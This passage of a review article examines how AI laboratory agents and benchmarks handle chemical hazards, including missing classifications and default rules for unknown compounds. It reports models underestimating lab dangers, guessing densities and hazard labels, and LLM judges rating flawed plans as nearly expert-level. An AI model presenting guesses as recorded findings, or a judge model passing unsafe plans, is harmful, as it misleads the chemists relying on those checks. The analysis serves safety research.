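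Some of those errors may be due to the questions rather than the models. One sample question gives the formula C₄H₁₀O and accepts only the structure of tert-butyl alcohol. Six other molecules have the same formula, including diethyl ether, which boils at a lower temperature and belongs in a more severe flammability category. An agent could get full marks in the test by guessing the intended molecule, which it should not do in a laboratory.

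Surana and colleagues also had six models write emergency advice for 100 chemicals, on subjects such as fire, protective clothing and first aid. A responder could have copied the right answers from the guidebook. Another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, compared the models' advice with the guidebook and marked each answer as wrong, partly correct or perfect. GPT-4o did best, with an average score of 52.7%.

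Numbers caused particular trouble. For distances, times and volumes, Surana and colleagues calculated the relative error:

error = |predicted value − correct value| / correct value

GPT-4o had the smallest average error, 2.0, meaning it was typically off by twice the correct value. If the guidebook recommended keeping people 330 feet away, an answer of 990 feet would have that error. The models often left numbers out or greatly overestimated them. An evacuation distance that is too large is usually safe, if inconvenient, but too high a value for T_max, the temperature limit in an agent's heating rule, could cause the accident the rule was meant to prevent.

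In the last part of the benchmark, the models answered 865 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes on hazardous materials. GPT-4o again did best, with 63.9%. ChemLLM, a model with extra training in chemistry, scored 47.3%, slightly below Phi-3, a general model about half its size. The quizzes are only a rough measure of chemical knowledge, since one sample question is about how often a truck driver must check the tyres. Surana and colleagues found that the models did better on workplace safety than on the more technical chemical topics.

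### From multiple choice to the laboratory bench

Multiple-choice questions have another weakness as a test of safety because they already contain the right answer, whereas an agent in a laboratory has to notice the hazard first. LabSafetyBench, a 2024 benchmark with 3,128 items, covers laboratory hazards in text and images, but not from the position of a robot about to act.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images of workbenches, fume hoods and sinks, taken through cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists. It included 164 tasks with different levels of risk. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second, more open test, they had to identify what was unsafe, work out what could go wrong and write a plan. The right plan was sometimes to stop and alert a person, or to refuse the task.

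The safety score in the table is the average of ten measures from the open test. The last column shows how often each model underestimated the danger of moderate- or high-risk tasks.

| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Danger underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1% | 52.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
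| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

Sun and colleagues report that scores dropped by an average of "32.0%", meaning percentage points, from the multiple-choice test to the open one. GPT-5.2 fell by 22.7 points, about 30% of its multiple-choice score. The tests use different scoring methods, so part of the drop may come from stricter marking. But people's scores fell by less than 5 points, which suggests that the models really did struggle with the open test. GPT-5.2 had the best safety score but still underestimated the danger in about a third of the riskier tasks.

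A lack of chemical knowledge did not explain all of these failures. Sun and colleagues found that the models paid too little attention to glassware and other transparent containers. A model might reproduce every hazard code for ether and still miss an open beaker of it beside the hotplate. When the researchers removed the safety standards from the prompts of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, both models did substantially worse on safety. The operators got better results by supplying the right rule even where a model's training had included it.

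The study also gives a reason to be careful about using one language model to check another's plans. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave GPT-5.2's plans an average of 86.6 out of 100, close to the 88.4 it gave the human plans. Only 50.0% of GPT-5.2's plans matched those of experts, compared with 85.4% of the human plans. The match rate is probably too harsh, since a plan can differ from the experts' and still be safe, but it showed a large difference that barely appeared in GPT-4o's scores.

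### What newer models have probably fixed

Many of these results are for older models, such as GPT-4o (2024) and o4-mini (2025), and developers have since released much stronger ones. The most recent safety scores come from *LabOPBench* (October 2026), a benchmark of laboratory decisions that reports two scores for each model. On experiment safety, GPT-5.5 scored 42.9% and 50.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.4% and 27.0%. These scores are low, but the safety section has only 21 questions, so the gap between 33.3% and 42.9% is just two questions, and chance alone could move a score by about 20 points in either direction.

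There is better evidence that newer models can read chemical structures. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 questions about molecules, such as how many rings a molecule has or which functional groups it contains. At their highest effort settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 95.9% and GPT-5.5 averaged 92.5%. A model that reliably recognises an azide or a peroxide in a structure could probably predict physical hazards better than o4-mini did. However, ordinary chemistry software produced the answer key for most of these questions, so an agent can get those answers without a language model.

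Newer models may also have improved at connecting names with structures, answering exam questions and recognising glassware. Better training should help with all three, because the information is available in published text or in the camera image. The same applies to the hazard codes of common chemicals. If someone repeated MolSafeEval with a current model, its score without the records could well be much higher, particularly for compounds with widely available data sheets.

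Recognising a chemical is different from judging its hazards. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5's caution may have depended more on recognising known molecules than on assessing risk.

### What better training cannot supply

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on information that was not public. They gave the models the ingredients and conditions of 640 reactions from their own automated laboratory and had them predict whether each reaction had worked. A simple statistical model trained on the laboratory's own data beat the best language model in seven of the eight reaction types. Claude Opus 5 did better on the eighth, which joins nitrogen to an aromatic ring. Giving the models more time to reason did not significantly improve their predictions, and most models, apart from the Claude models, were too optimistic.

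This test measured whether reactions work, not whether they are dangerous, and the statistical model had the advantage of learning from the same laboratory's data. That advantage matters for safety too, because whether a mixture decomposes at 60 °C or 90 °C also depends on details that someone has to measure. The Chemical Safety Board found that companies did not usually share such measurements, so a language model has few to learn from.

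There is no hazard data to share for a compound that nobody has made before. A stronger model may make a better guess about the intermediate in the sodium hydride reaction, but the intermediate is still "not assessed". Training on more text would not resolve the conflicting labels for metamizole unless the text included better evidence.

Even a correct answer from memory lacks information that a record can provide. Suppose a model gives H360 for DMF. The code is right, but the answer doesn't reliably show whether it came from the EU's harmonised list, a supplier's data sheet or a similar solvent, or which version of the rules applied. If the model names a source, someone still has to check it. The EU also keeps revising its list after a model's training ends.

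A model could still do better than a lookup on the combination of sodium hydride and DMF. Neither chemical's hazard codes cover it, but chemists have published warnings about it since at least 1982, so a well-trained model may warn of the danger without a database. MolSafeEval could not have measured this, because it tests molecules one at a time. The warning would be enough to stop the agent from heating the flask, but not to set a safe temperature.

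## How do today's laboratory agents check for chemical hazards?

A warning about heating sodium hydride in DMF prevents an accident only if the agent's software finds it before the heater comes on and can then keep the heater off. Developers have handled these two steps in very different ways. Their agents check different sources at different times and respond differently when a source has no entry for a chemical.

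### Lists that can stop a run

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, one of the first language-model agents to run chemistry on a robot. ChemCrow connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to 18 tools, including literature search, a reaction planner and IBM's RoboRXN synthesis robot. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, chose a tool and an input, received the result, and repeated these steps until it had an answer. ChemCrow used the robot to make the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts.

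Three of the tools deal with safety, and the software runs two of them automatically when a user requests a synthesis. The first looks up the requested molecule's CAS number on official lists of chemical weapons and their precursors. The run stops immediately if there is a match and otherwise continues, as it did in the published example of paracetamol.

It is reasonable to treat a chemical missing from a legal list as "not controlled", but these lists cover weapons, not laboratory accidents, and neither sodium hydride nor DMF is on them. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), a survey of safeguards for scientific agents, describes the tool as protection against malicious commands. A compound that nobody has made before has no CAS number, so the lookup can't match it either.

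The second automatic tool, ExplosiveCheck, searches PubChem for the molecule and issues a warning or an error if its GHS rating is "Explosive". It would flag TNT but would find no such rating for DMF, which assessors have examined, or for the new intermediate, which they haven't. This repeats the closed-world error in a system that controls a robot. The tool also checks the molecule the user wants to make, whereas the danger in the sodium hydride example comes from the reagent and the solvent.

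Developers still offer GHS lookups. Edison Scientific's *Molecules*, a commercial chemistry agent that first appeared in May 2025, can check GHS classifications when answering a user's question. Other early systems used different protections. According to *Risks of AI Scientists*, CLAIRify constrained the order of steps in a synthesis, and SciGuard combined safety tools with a long-term memory.

### When a language model fills the gap

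ChemCrow's third safety tool summarizes a molecule's hazards under four headings: danger to the operator, GHS information, environmental risks and societal impact. GPT-4 writes the summary from PubChem data. Where PubChem has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap from its own knowledge, but it must state this. Bran and colleagues write that this "ensures complete, accessible information".

A summary can include all four parts even when the evidence for them is incomplete. For the new intermediate, GPT-4 would have to write every part itself, and the result would look much like the summary for DMF apart from the notice. A chemist who reads the notice can treat the rest as a suggestion. But if another program extracts only the phrase "low acute toxicity", nothing distinguishes the guess from a recorded finding. GPT-4 must also follow its instructions every time for the notice to appear.

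Mixing recorded hazards with model guesses does limited harm in ChemCrow, because the summary doesn't permit or block anything and the software asks the user's permission before it starts the robot. The same summary would be much more dangerous if it were used to decide whether a robot may proceed. A safer format would keep recorded hazards and model guesses in separate fields, so that a rule could use one without the other.

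A second language model may not catch factual errors in the first one's answers. Bran and colleagues had expert chemists and a GPT-4 evaluator compare ChemCrow's answers with those of GPT-4 without tools. The chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers, but the evaluator rated plain GPT-4's higher on average, typically because they were fluent and seemed complete, even though the chemists found factual errors in them.

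Some software fills gaps in hazard data with better-supported estimates. *O-QT Assistant* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents that interpret results from the OECD QSAR Toolbox, a program that toxicologists use for read-across. A read-across estimate comes with a list of the tested compounds it is based on. However, the agents write reports for regulatory toxicology and don't control a laboratory.

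### Guessed densities and yes-or-no hazards

Language models can also supply the numbers that a robot uses. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a plain-language request into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The system calculates amounts with ordinary code, but that code queries a language model for each chemical's density and molecular weight.

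For a new compound, a database would return nothing and the calculation would stop, but a language model will usually return a number. If it gives a density of 0.9 grams per millilitre for a liquid whose true density is 1.2, the robot will dispense a third too much.

The agent can also look up the wrong chemical. One test used a 28% solution of ammonia in water, but the agent passed only the name "ammonia" to the calculation tool and got the wrong concentration. If it had used the same name to look up hazards, it could have retrieved the record for ammonia gas. In another run, the system left density out of its calculations but flagged the omission in its output table, so the expert working with it knew to ask for a correction. The system then recalculated the volumes.

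*LabBuilder* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) designs simulated laboratories for robots, placing benches, instruments and bottles. Its hazard labels come from a language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which marked each item in a collection of 176 as true or false for properties such as flammable, explosive, acid and oxidiser.

Gemini has to set each hazard label to true or false, even when it has little information about the chemical, because the labels have no value for "unknown". One label covers "volatile or toxic", so a solvent that evaporates easily and a poisonous salt can have the same value. The software then uses the labels to keep flammable chemicals away from heat and incompatible chemicals apart.

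LabBuilder was tested on 30 experiments. Its safety score is the average

s̄ = (1/N) × Σ g_i × s_i

where s_i measures how well room i follows a safety rule, and g_i is 1 if the room contains every item the experiment needs and 0 if it doesn't. For keeping flammables away from heat, the score was 0.725. Only 25 of the 30 rooms had all their items, so the average among those rooms was 0.87. When Cao and colleagues removed the labels and other descriptions, the overall score fell to 0.452. The score for separating incompatible chemicals barely changed, from 0.716 to 0.701.

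These scores measure only whether a room follows the labels, so they can't reveal a wrong label. If Gemini had labeled ether as not flammable, the software could have put it next to a hotplate without lowering the score.

The labels also describe only the items that go into an experiment. One of the published protocols uses trifluoroacetic acid to remove a protecting group from tert-butyl carbazate. Its hazard list includes a corrosive acid, a flammable solvent and, unusually, a hazard of the reaction itself, the gas that forms when the acid is neutralised. The expected product is hydrazine, initially as a salt. Hydrazine is toxic and may cause cancer, but the protocol calls it only the "deprotected product". LabBuilder's automatic validation would not flag this, because it checks only that every item exists in its collection and that every step has the required fields.

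### A safe set with missing values

*Safe-SDL*, which writes each safety limit as a function that must not rise above zero, combines the limits into a set of safe states:

C = {x : c_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m}

A state x is in C only if it satisfies all m limits. *Safe-SDL* calls the limits on chemical compatibility the "Knowledge Boundary".

For each operation, the software registers the agent's request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the result against these limits. The robot acts only after these steps, and the software then confirms the new state. If any step fails, the software aborts the operation, returns the system to its earlier state and records what happened. It can release a reserved instrument but can't undo a chemical reaction, so it has to check that the chemicals are compatible before the robot moves.

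For quantities that change continuously, *Safe-SDL* adds a control barrier function, which slows a process as it approaches a limit. If a reactor must stay below 80 °C, the margin is h = 80 − T, and the rule can take the form

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ sets how quickly the process may use up its margin. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm at most 1 °C per minute at 70 °C and 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C. If the agent requests 3 °C per minute at 70 °C, the controller substitutes the closest permitted value, 1 °C per minute.

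This works only if the controller can cool the reactor at least as fast as the reaction heats it. Suppose the cooling system can lower the temperature by 2 °C per minute, but at 79 °C the reaction raises it by 5 °C per minute. No available setting can then keep the reactor below its limit. The guarantee for temperature therefore also depends on the heat of the reaction, which the reactor equations require and nobody has measured for a new compound.

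Compatibility is harder still. For chemicals i and j, one could define

- c_ij(x) = 1 if both are in the same vessel and the table marks them as incompatible
- c_ij(x) = 0 if the table marks them as compatible or they are in different vessels

If two chemicals are in the same vessel and the compatibility table has no entry for the pair, c_ij has no value. The condition c_ij(x) ≤ 0 is then neither true nor false, so the definition of C doesn't determine whether the state is safe. The formula works only if every limit has a numerical value in every state. A thermometer can provide that value for a temperature limit, but a compatibility table can't when the entry is missing.

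A missing entry doesn't always matter. If the table marks sodium hydride and DMF as incompatible, the flask is outside C whatever the intermediate does. But if the agent uses THF instead, the flask contains sodium hydride, its mineral oil, THF, the starting molecule and the intermediate, which make ten pairs. Even if the table marks all six pairs of known chemicals as compatible, the four pairs that include the intermediate have no entry.

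A programmer has to put something in those four places. Entering 0 produces a large set, C_large, which contains every state without a known incompatibility. Entering 1 produces a small one, C_small, which contains only states where every pair is known to be compatible. If the entries in the table are right, the states that really are compatible lie somewhere between the two:

C_small ⊆ C_true ⊆ C_large

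C_large allows the agent to mix the intermediate with anything, while C_small prevents it from making the intermediate at all, because the intermediate forms in contact with the solvent. The THF flask, like any other flask where a new compound meets mutually compatible chemicals, is in C_large but not in C_small. *Safe-SDL* can keep a laboratory inside whichever set the programmer chose, but the mathematics provides no evidence about which choice was right.

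### Compatibility tables in simulation

Google's VERID, the digital-twin system described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, builds on *Safe-SDL*. Its simulation checks for forbidden combinations of chemicals, collisions, and overfull containers. When the agent sends an approved block of commands to the robot, the software checks the block again.

The simulation stopped at least one real mistake, when an agent tried to lower eight pipette channels, which together span at least 72.0 millimetres, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. After the simulation rejected the step, the agent switched to seven channels. But every trial used food dyes and water, so none tested whether the compatibility table catches a dangerous combination. The paper also doesn't specify where the table comes from or what the software does when a pair is missing from it.

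VERID has an important advantage over a simple lookup because its digital twin records what is in each well. The software could therefore check a new chemical against everything already there. The same approach could help check what goes into a waste bottle.

However, the twin's record can differ from what is in the well. In one trial, a film of dye inside the pipette tips added 4.9 microlitres to each well, an excess of about 41%. In another, dye settled at the bottom of the wells, and each dilution step carried over 68–70% of it instead of 50%. These errors only spoiled the measurements in the dye trials, but with reactive chemicals the software could approve an addition based on the wrong contents.

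The simulator may also miss reaction products. It tracks volumes, pipette tips, positions and time, but its published description doesn't include chemical reactions. After sodium hydride reacted with the starting molecule, the simulator might still list only the two original chemicals. There would be no entry for the intermediate to check unless the agent or a person added one.

### Twelve refusals in Toronto

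The Toronto agent that measured the products of an oxidant screen had some of the most thoroughly documented checks. Liu and colleagues report that the software refused or deferred 12 (2.6%) of the agent's 465 tool calls during the campaign.

| Reason for the refusal or delay | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent had repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
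| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not enabled the agent | 1 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |

Nine of these requests were stopped on the laboratory server, and the other three were stopped by software on the instrument's computer. Each refusal came with a reason, which the agent used to change its approach. For example, when the researcher had not yet enabled the agent, it posted its request in the shared project room. The agent never submitted a job with an unapproved method or exceeded the limit on injections.

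Liu and colleagues describe the checks as "operational rather than chemical" and state that the checks don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. In this campaign, that was left to chemists, who reviewed the design and prepared the plate. Each reaction used only about 0.2 milligrams of the starting material. But the plate contained strong oxidisers such as potassium permanganate in a flammable solvent, and the checks would have worked the same way if the wells had held something more dangerous.

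Liu and colleagues suggest, in a single sentence, adding a chemical safety agent that could assess the hazards before a researcher approves the campaign's limits. The agent, El Agente Seguro, was described by Kang, Leong and colleagues in a preprint posted on ChemRxiv in June 2026. The two systems were separate in the Toronto campaign, although six of the eight people behind the Toronto study also worked on El Agente Seguro.

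It makes sense to check for hazards before approval, because nobody has mixed anything yet. But one check isn't enough, because people can change a plan after approving it, as the Toronto researcher did with the injection limit. A few more injections did no harm, but a change to the temperature or the solvent could invalidate the earlier assessment, so the software would need to repeat it after any such change.

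Some of the Toronto safeguards also remain untested. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, and Liu and colleagues have not yet tried a run in which a dangerous condition pauses the work until a person decides what to do.

### Self-checks and human review

AutoLabs checks its own procedures before sending them to the robot. In one version, a language model checks seven points: the number of steps, units, waiting times, plates, solvents, transfers and the format of each addition. In the other, a model reviews the whole procedure for any mistake, up to five times.

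Neither version has a dedicated check for chemical hazards. The solvent check comes closest because it covers whether a solvent suits the chemicals and the reaction. It might catch sodium hydride in DMF, but only if the model happened to recall the danger. The open-ended review also depends on the model's recall.

Such checks can miss hazards such as a build-up of pressure. One of the test experiments heats ammonia solutions of up to 12 moles per litre at 60 °C overnight. A solution that strong boils below 60 °C, so the pressure will rise if the vial is tightly capped. The system's instructions recommend capping volatile solvents, which is sensible at room temperature, but none of the seven points deals with pressure.

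The self-checks made the chemical amounts more accurate, as intended. The best configuration, which combined several agents with a reasoning model and the seven-point check, had an average error in chemical amounts of about 3% of the range used in each experiment. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, so a current model would probably do better. Accurate amounts matter for safety, but they don't prevent the robot from dispensing a dangerous mixture.

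Even an experienced human reviewer can miss errors. In tests by Panapitiya and colleagues, a systems engineer with deep experience of the robot worked with AutoLabs on all five experiments. The engineer's corrections improved most of the results, but several errors remained. One procedure left out important stirring commands, another assigned caps and stirring speeds to the wrong plates, and a third set a stirring speed of zero.

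Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that an expert concentrating on the main chemical additions can easily miss details such as stirring. This can be dangerous because, without stirring, a reagent can build up in one part of a vial and then react all at once when something mixes it.

Three data scientists and software engineers also tried AutoLabs, answering its questions without actively correcting it. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their procedures were less accurate than those AutoLabs produced using its own judgement. Requiring human approval therefore offers little protection unless the person knows the chemistry and has a clear list of what to check.

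### What each check can stop

The table compares the systems by the chemical information they use and what happens when it is missing.

| System | Source of chemical information | When it is used | If there is no entry | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemCrow, weapons check | Official lists | When a user requests a synthesis | The run continues | The run |
| ChemCrow, ExplosiveCheck | GHS data in PubChem | When a user requests a synthesis | No explosive rating to act on | Gives a warning or error |
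| ChemCrow, safety summary | PubChem and GPT-4 | During planning | GPT-4 may fill the gap, with a notice | Nothing by itself |
| *Safe-SDL* | Compatibility limits | Before each physical operation | The limit has no value | The operation |
| VERID | Compatibility table | In simulation, before the robot acts | Not specified | The block of commands |
| Toronto agent | None in its safety checks | Before each measurement | Does not arise | The request |
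| AutoLabs | A language model | While writing the procedure | The model can still give a number | Nothing on grounds of hazard |
| LabBuilder | Labels from Gemini | While arranging a simulated room | The model still chooses true or false | A proposed layout |

Chemical hazard information and the ability to stop a machine are mostly found in different systems. ChemCrow's summary covers the widest range of hazards but can't block anything, while the Toronto software can refuse any request but has no information about the chemicals. *Safe-SDL* and VERID are designed to combine the two, but both need a compatibility table that someone else has to fill in.

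The plan to heat sodium hydride in DMF would pass both of ChemCrow's automatic checks. It would also pass the Toronto checks if the method was on the approved list and the instrument was free. *Safe-SDL* or VERID could stop it, but only if someone had already entered that pair of chemicals in the table.

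## What should an agent do when a hazard is unclassified?

Someone has to decide what an agent does when a chemical has no entry in its hazard table. Laboratories faced this problem long before they were automated, and regulators, universities and drug companies have written rules for chemicals that nobody has assessed. Most of these rules deal with poisons and help much less with explosions.

### What US rules require for a new substance

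The US laboratory standard, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), has separate rules for three kinds of substance that a laboratory makes:

- If the laboratory knows the composition and makes the substance only for its own use, the employer must determine whether it is hazardous.
- If the substance is a by-product of unknown composition, the employer must assume that it is hazardous and apply the laboratory's written safety plan.
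- If the laboratory makes the substance for an outside user, the ordinary rules on labels and safety data sheets apply.

The intermediate in the sodium hydride reaction comes under the first rule, because the agent drew its structure in advance. But the standard doesn't specify what the employer should conclude when there are no data. It defines a hazardous chemical as one classified as a health hazard or a simple asphyxiant, so explosiveness, a physical hazard, doesn't count. Classifiers work from existing data, so an employer could search, find nothing and treat the intermediate as harmless. The unidentified residue in the same flask would get stricter treatment, although nobody knows the hazards of either.

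Professional guidance closes part of the gap. An advisory appendix to the standard recommends assuming that every substance of unknown toxicity is toxic. The appendix draws on the National Research Council's *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011), a widely used American handbook whose chapter on working with chemicals applies the same assumption to all new compounds. Harvard University's *Chemical Hygiene Plan* (2026) still includes the rule about unknown toxicity.

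The appendix also recommends assuming that a mixture is more toxic than its most toxic ingredient. This is much more cautious than the GHS correction for mixtures, which gives unknown ingredients the average toxicity of the known ones.

None of these documents has an equivalent default for explosions. The Texas Woman's University procedure *Novel Chemicals with Unknown Hazards* advises using a fume hood and treating every spill as a major one, but it recommends a blast shield only if someone already suspects that a new compound may be explosive.

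Some of the guidance conflicts with autonomous operation. Harvard's plan advises avoiding unattended experiments where possible, and the appendix recommends that other workers check on them periodically. An agent that runs overnight needs a substitute for those checks, such as a temperature sensor that can switch off the heater without the agent's involvement.

### Exposure bands

An agent that assumes a compound is toxic still needs to know how much containment to use. For airborne chemicals, safety specialists normally rely on an occupational exposure limit, the concentration that workers can breathe during a shift without expected harm. Lentz, Seaton and colleagues (2019), in *The NIOSH Occupational Exposure Banding Process for Chemical Risk Management*, estimate that only about 1,000 of the more than 85,000 chemicals in the US commercial inventory have an authoritative limit. For the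 rest, they describe a method from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) that assigns each chemical to one of five exposure bands.

| Band | Target for dust (mg/m³) | Target for gas or vapour (ppm) | Can H-codes alone assign it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 10 | Above 100 | No |
| B | Above 1, up to 10 | Above 10, up to 100 | No |
| C | Above 0.1, up to 1 | Above 1, up to 10 | Yes, for example H302 |
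| D | Above 0.01, up to 0.1 | Above 0.1, up to 1 | Yes, for example H300 in Category 2 |
| E | 0.01 or below | 0.1 or below | Yes, for example H300 in Category 1 |

The NIOSH banding process has three tiers. In Tier 1, the user looks up the chemical's health hazard codes, finds the band for each and keeps the strictest. Tier 2 uses toxicity data from prescribed sources, and the user can assign a band only if the amount of data scores at least 30. Tier 3 depends on a toxicologist's judgement.

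Tier 1 can't assign a band to a chemical that has no health hazard codes. It also never assigns the two mildest bands, because the codes alone don't justify that much confidence. Tier 1 therefore can't turn a missing code into a finding of low toxicity, as a simple database search can.

Lentz and colleagues compared Tier 1 bands with existing exposure limits for 606 chemicals. The band contained the limit or was stricter for 91% of them, compared with 98% for Tier 2. Tier 1 would have allowed too much exposure to about 50 of the chemicals. Because all 606 had exposure limits, toxicologists had probably studied them more than most. A chemical with fewer data could be missing the one code that would have put it in a stricter band.

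A program could carry out Tier 1 quickly, but it would return no band for the new intermediate, so the operators would still need a default.

### The drug industry's default

Drug companies have had a default for unclassified compounds for decades. In the late 1980s, their chemists began making new compounds faster than safety staff could assess them, according to *Occupational health categorization and compound handling practice systems* (Ader, Farris and Ku, 2005). Five companies worked out a common approach, then adapted it to their own products and equipment. A typical version has four categories, from low toxicity, which allows open handling, to highly potent, which requires isolation equipment such as a glove box. A new compound without enough data goes into Category 3, "potent", "until proven otherwise".

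Ader and colleagues, who run a consultancy that advises companies on such systems, recommend that staff first assess each compound by its structure, biological mechanism and the disease it is meant to treat, rather than apply the default to everything. An agent's intermediate often has no known mechanism or medical use, so only its structure can be assessed.

In *Considerations for establishing occupational exposure limits for small molecule kinase inhibitors*, Nicholas, Morinello and colleagues (2026) propose a default band of exposure limits for new kinase inhibitors with few data. These drugs, most of them for cancer, block enzymes called kinases. The researchers estimated limits for 83 of them by dividing the lowest daily dose by a series of safety factors, and the results ranged from 0.05 to 96 micrograms per cubic metre. Their default band is 1 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, which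 they consider protective for most of the family.

By their figures, 18% of the drugs, or about 15, had estimated limits below 1 microgram. The default would have been too lax for those drugs and stricter than necessary for any with a limit of 10 micrograms or more. These drugs are closely related, approved and well studied, so a single default for everything an agent might make would fit much less well.

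### When the sources disagree

An agent may also find conflicting classifications. ECHA's *Tips for users of Chemicals in the work place* (2016) advises users to check first that the suppliers are selling the same thing. If the EU has a harmonised classification, the user must apply it. Otherwise, the user should encourage the suppliers to agree. If they still disagree, the user can adopt the strictest classification, adopt the best-supported one and document why, seek advice, or classify the chemical independently.

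Software can easily apply the strictest classification if it compares the sources one hazard at a time. In ECHA's example, one supplier labels a chemical "corrosive, harmful if swallowed" and another labels it "irritant, toxic if swallowed". Neither label is stricter overall, so the cautious choice is to combine them as "corrosive, toxic if swallowed".

Choosing the best-supported classification requires what ECHA calls "sufficient competence", so a qualified person should make the choice and sign it. An agent can collect the evidence for that decision.

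If one source has classified a hazard and another has not assessed it, the agent should use the classification, because the two sources don't conflict. For sodium hydride, the agent should use H228, the US supplier's code for a flammable solid, even though Japan's entry is "Classification not possible".

### Six ways to respond to a blank

The simplest response is to stop. This prevents any accident with the compound, and it is only a minor setback when there is a good alternative, such as using THF instead of DMF. But every new compound starts out unclassified, so an agent with this rule could never make one. The agent also has to stop before it mixes the chemicals, because switching off the stirrer or the cooling during a reaction may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

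The agent can instead treat the compound as belonging to the worst plausible class and continue work with more protection, as in the drug industry. The compound's structure and test results for related compounds can show which classes are plausible. If every imaginable hazard counted, even an ordinary white powder would need precautions against both extreme toxicity and explosion. The main drawbacks are slower work and more expensive equipment. Someone could also later mistake the default class for a finding, so the record needs to mark it as an assumption.

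Inferring the hazard is faster, because read-across and other methods can predict it from a compound's structure before the compound is made. The agent should always store the prediction with its error. Where an explosion is possible, that error is usually so large that the agent should use the prediction only to add precautions.

A test provides direct evidence about the compound. Calorimetry needs only a few milligrams, but the robot has to make them before anyone knows how the compound behaves. Each test also covers only one hazard, in one physical form.

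A smaller batch limits the damage from an explosion, fire or spill, whatever the cause, so reducing the scale helps even when nobody has any data on the hazard. For the same reason, the appendix to the US standard recommends extra review before scaling up a reaction. But a small batch gives less protection against a very potent poison, and a small run without incident is weak evidence that a large one will be safe.

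Finally, the agent can ask a person, who may remember an accident that no database contains. The US standard already requires each laboratory's plan to specify which operations need prior approval. Harvard's list includes procedures that could cause a violent reaction, and a senior member of the laboratory or someone with more experience of similar procedures must give the approval. Software could enforce such a list. However, an expert may know no more than the agent about a compound that nobody has made.

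### A worked decision

These options can be compared by estimating what each is worth on average. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agent wants to run a reaction with a new compound, and:

- the chance p that the compound is energetic enough to explode is 2%
- the loss L if it explodes is 10,000
- the benefit B of the experiment is 50
- a test costs 10, catches 95% of dangerous compounds and clears 90% of safe ones

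To keep the sums simple, assume that every dangerous compound explodes if the agent runs the reaction, and that the laboratory gets the benefit of any experiment it runs. Stopping is worth 0. Running at once is worth

B − pL = 50 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −150

If the agent tests first, it runs the reaction only when the test clears the compound. That happens with 90% of safe compounds and 5% of dangerous ones, so testing first is worth

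0.98 × 0.90 × 50 + 0.02 × 0.05 × (50 − 10,000) − 10 ≈ 24

Testing is therefore the best of the three, even though it wrongly blocks one safe compound in ten.

If a batch one-tenth the size reduces the loss to 1,000 and provides the same benefit, running it at once is worth 50 − 20 = 30, and testing it first is worth about 33. An agent that would otherwise run the full batch untested gains 180 by making the batch smaller, slightly more than the 174 it would gain by testing the full batch first.

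This holds only if the smaller batch is as useful as the full one. If it were only half as useful, testing and running it would be worth about 11, and the agent would do better to test first and run the full batch.

### When nobody knows the 2%

The calculation is the same whether the 2% comes from tests on 1,000 similar compounds or from a programmer's guess. For a new compound, it will often be closer to the guess. The table shows the results for three values of p.

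| Chance that the compound is dangerous | Run full batch | Test, then run full batch | Run small batch | Test, then run small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 34 | 49 | 35 |
| 2% | −150 | 24 | 30 | 33 |
| 10% | −950 | −19 | −50 | 26 |

Running at once is the best option if the chance is 0.1% but disastrous if it is 10%. Testing and then running a small batch is worth between 26 and 35 across that range, and is worse than stopping only when the chance is above about 38%. An agent that can't estimate the chance can therefore still choose well if someone can justify an upper limit on it.

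Running the full batch untested is much harder to justify. With these numbers, it is better than stopping only if the chance that the compound is dangerous is below 0.5%. To show that with 95% confidence, the agent would need data on about 600 similar compounds, none of them dangerous. For a new family of compounds, there may be no data on similar compounds.

The test's accuracy may be uncertain too. If it detects only half of the dangerous compounds, testing and running the full batch is worth −65, while the small batch is still worth about 25. The calculation also leaves out the danger of making the test sample and assigns a value to injuries. Laboratories can disagree about that value, as the two batch limits proposed after the Texas Tech explosion showed.

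### Does assuming danger halt discovery?

Treating every unclassified hazard as dangerous stops work on new compounds if "dangerous" means "forbidden", as it does when a programmer marks every unknown pair of chemicals as incompatible. If, for illustration, 20 of 1,000 new compounds were dangerous, forbidding all 1,000 would avoid those 20 and give up 980 safe ones.

The drug industry's experience is the best evidence that caution about unclassified hazards doesn't have to stop work. Ader and colleagues report that by 2005, category systems were standard practice across the industry's research and manufacturing. Companies handled new compounds as potent by default, but they continued to develop drugs because the default determined what equipment they used, not whether they could proceed. Since 2001, US regulators have approved 86 kinase inhibitors, the family for which Nicholas and colleagues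 now propose a strict default.

These companies have money for containment equipment, and their default covers toxicity. The same rule would be a greater burden on a university group with one fume hood. Even so, an agent can often continue by changing the plan, for example by staying below the temperature limit for self-reactive substances.

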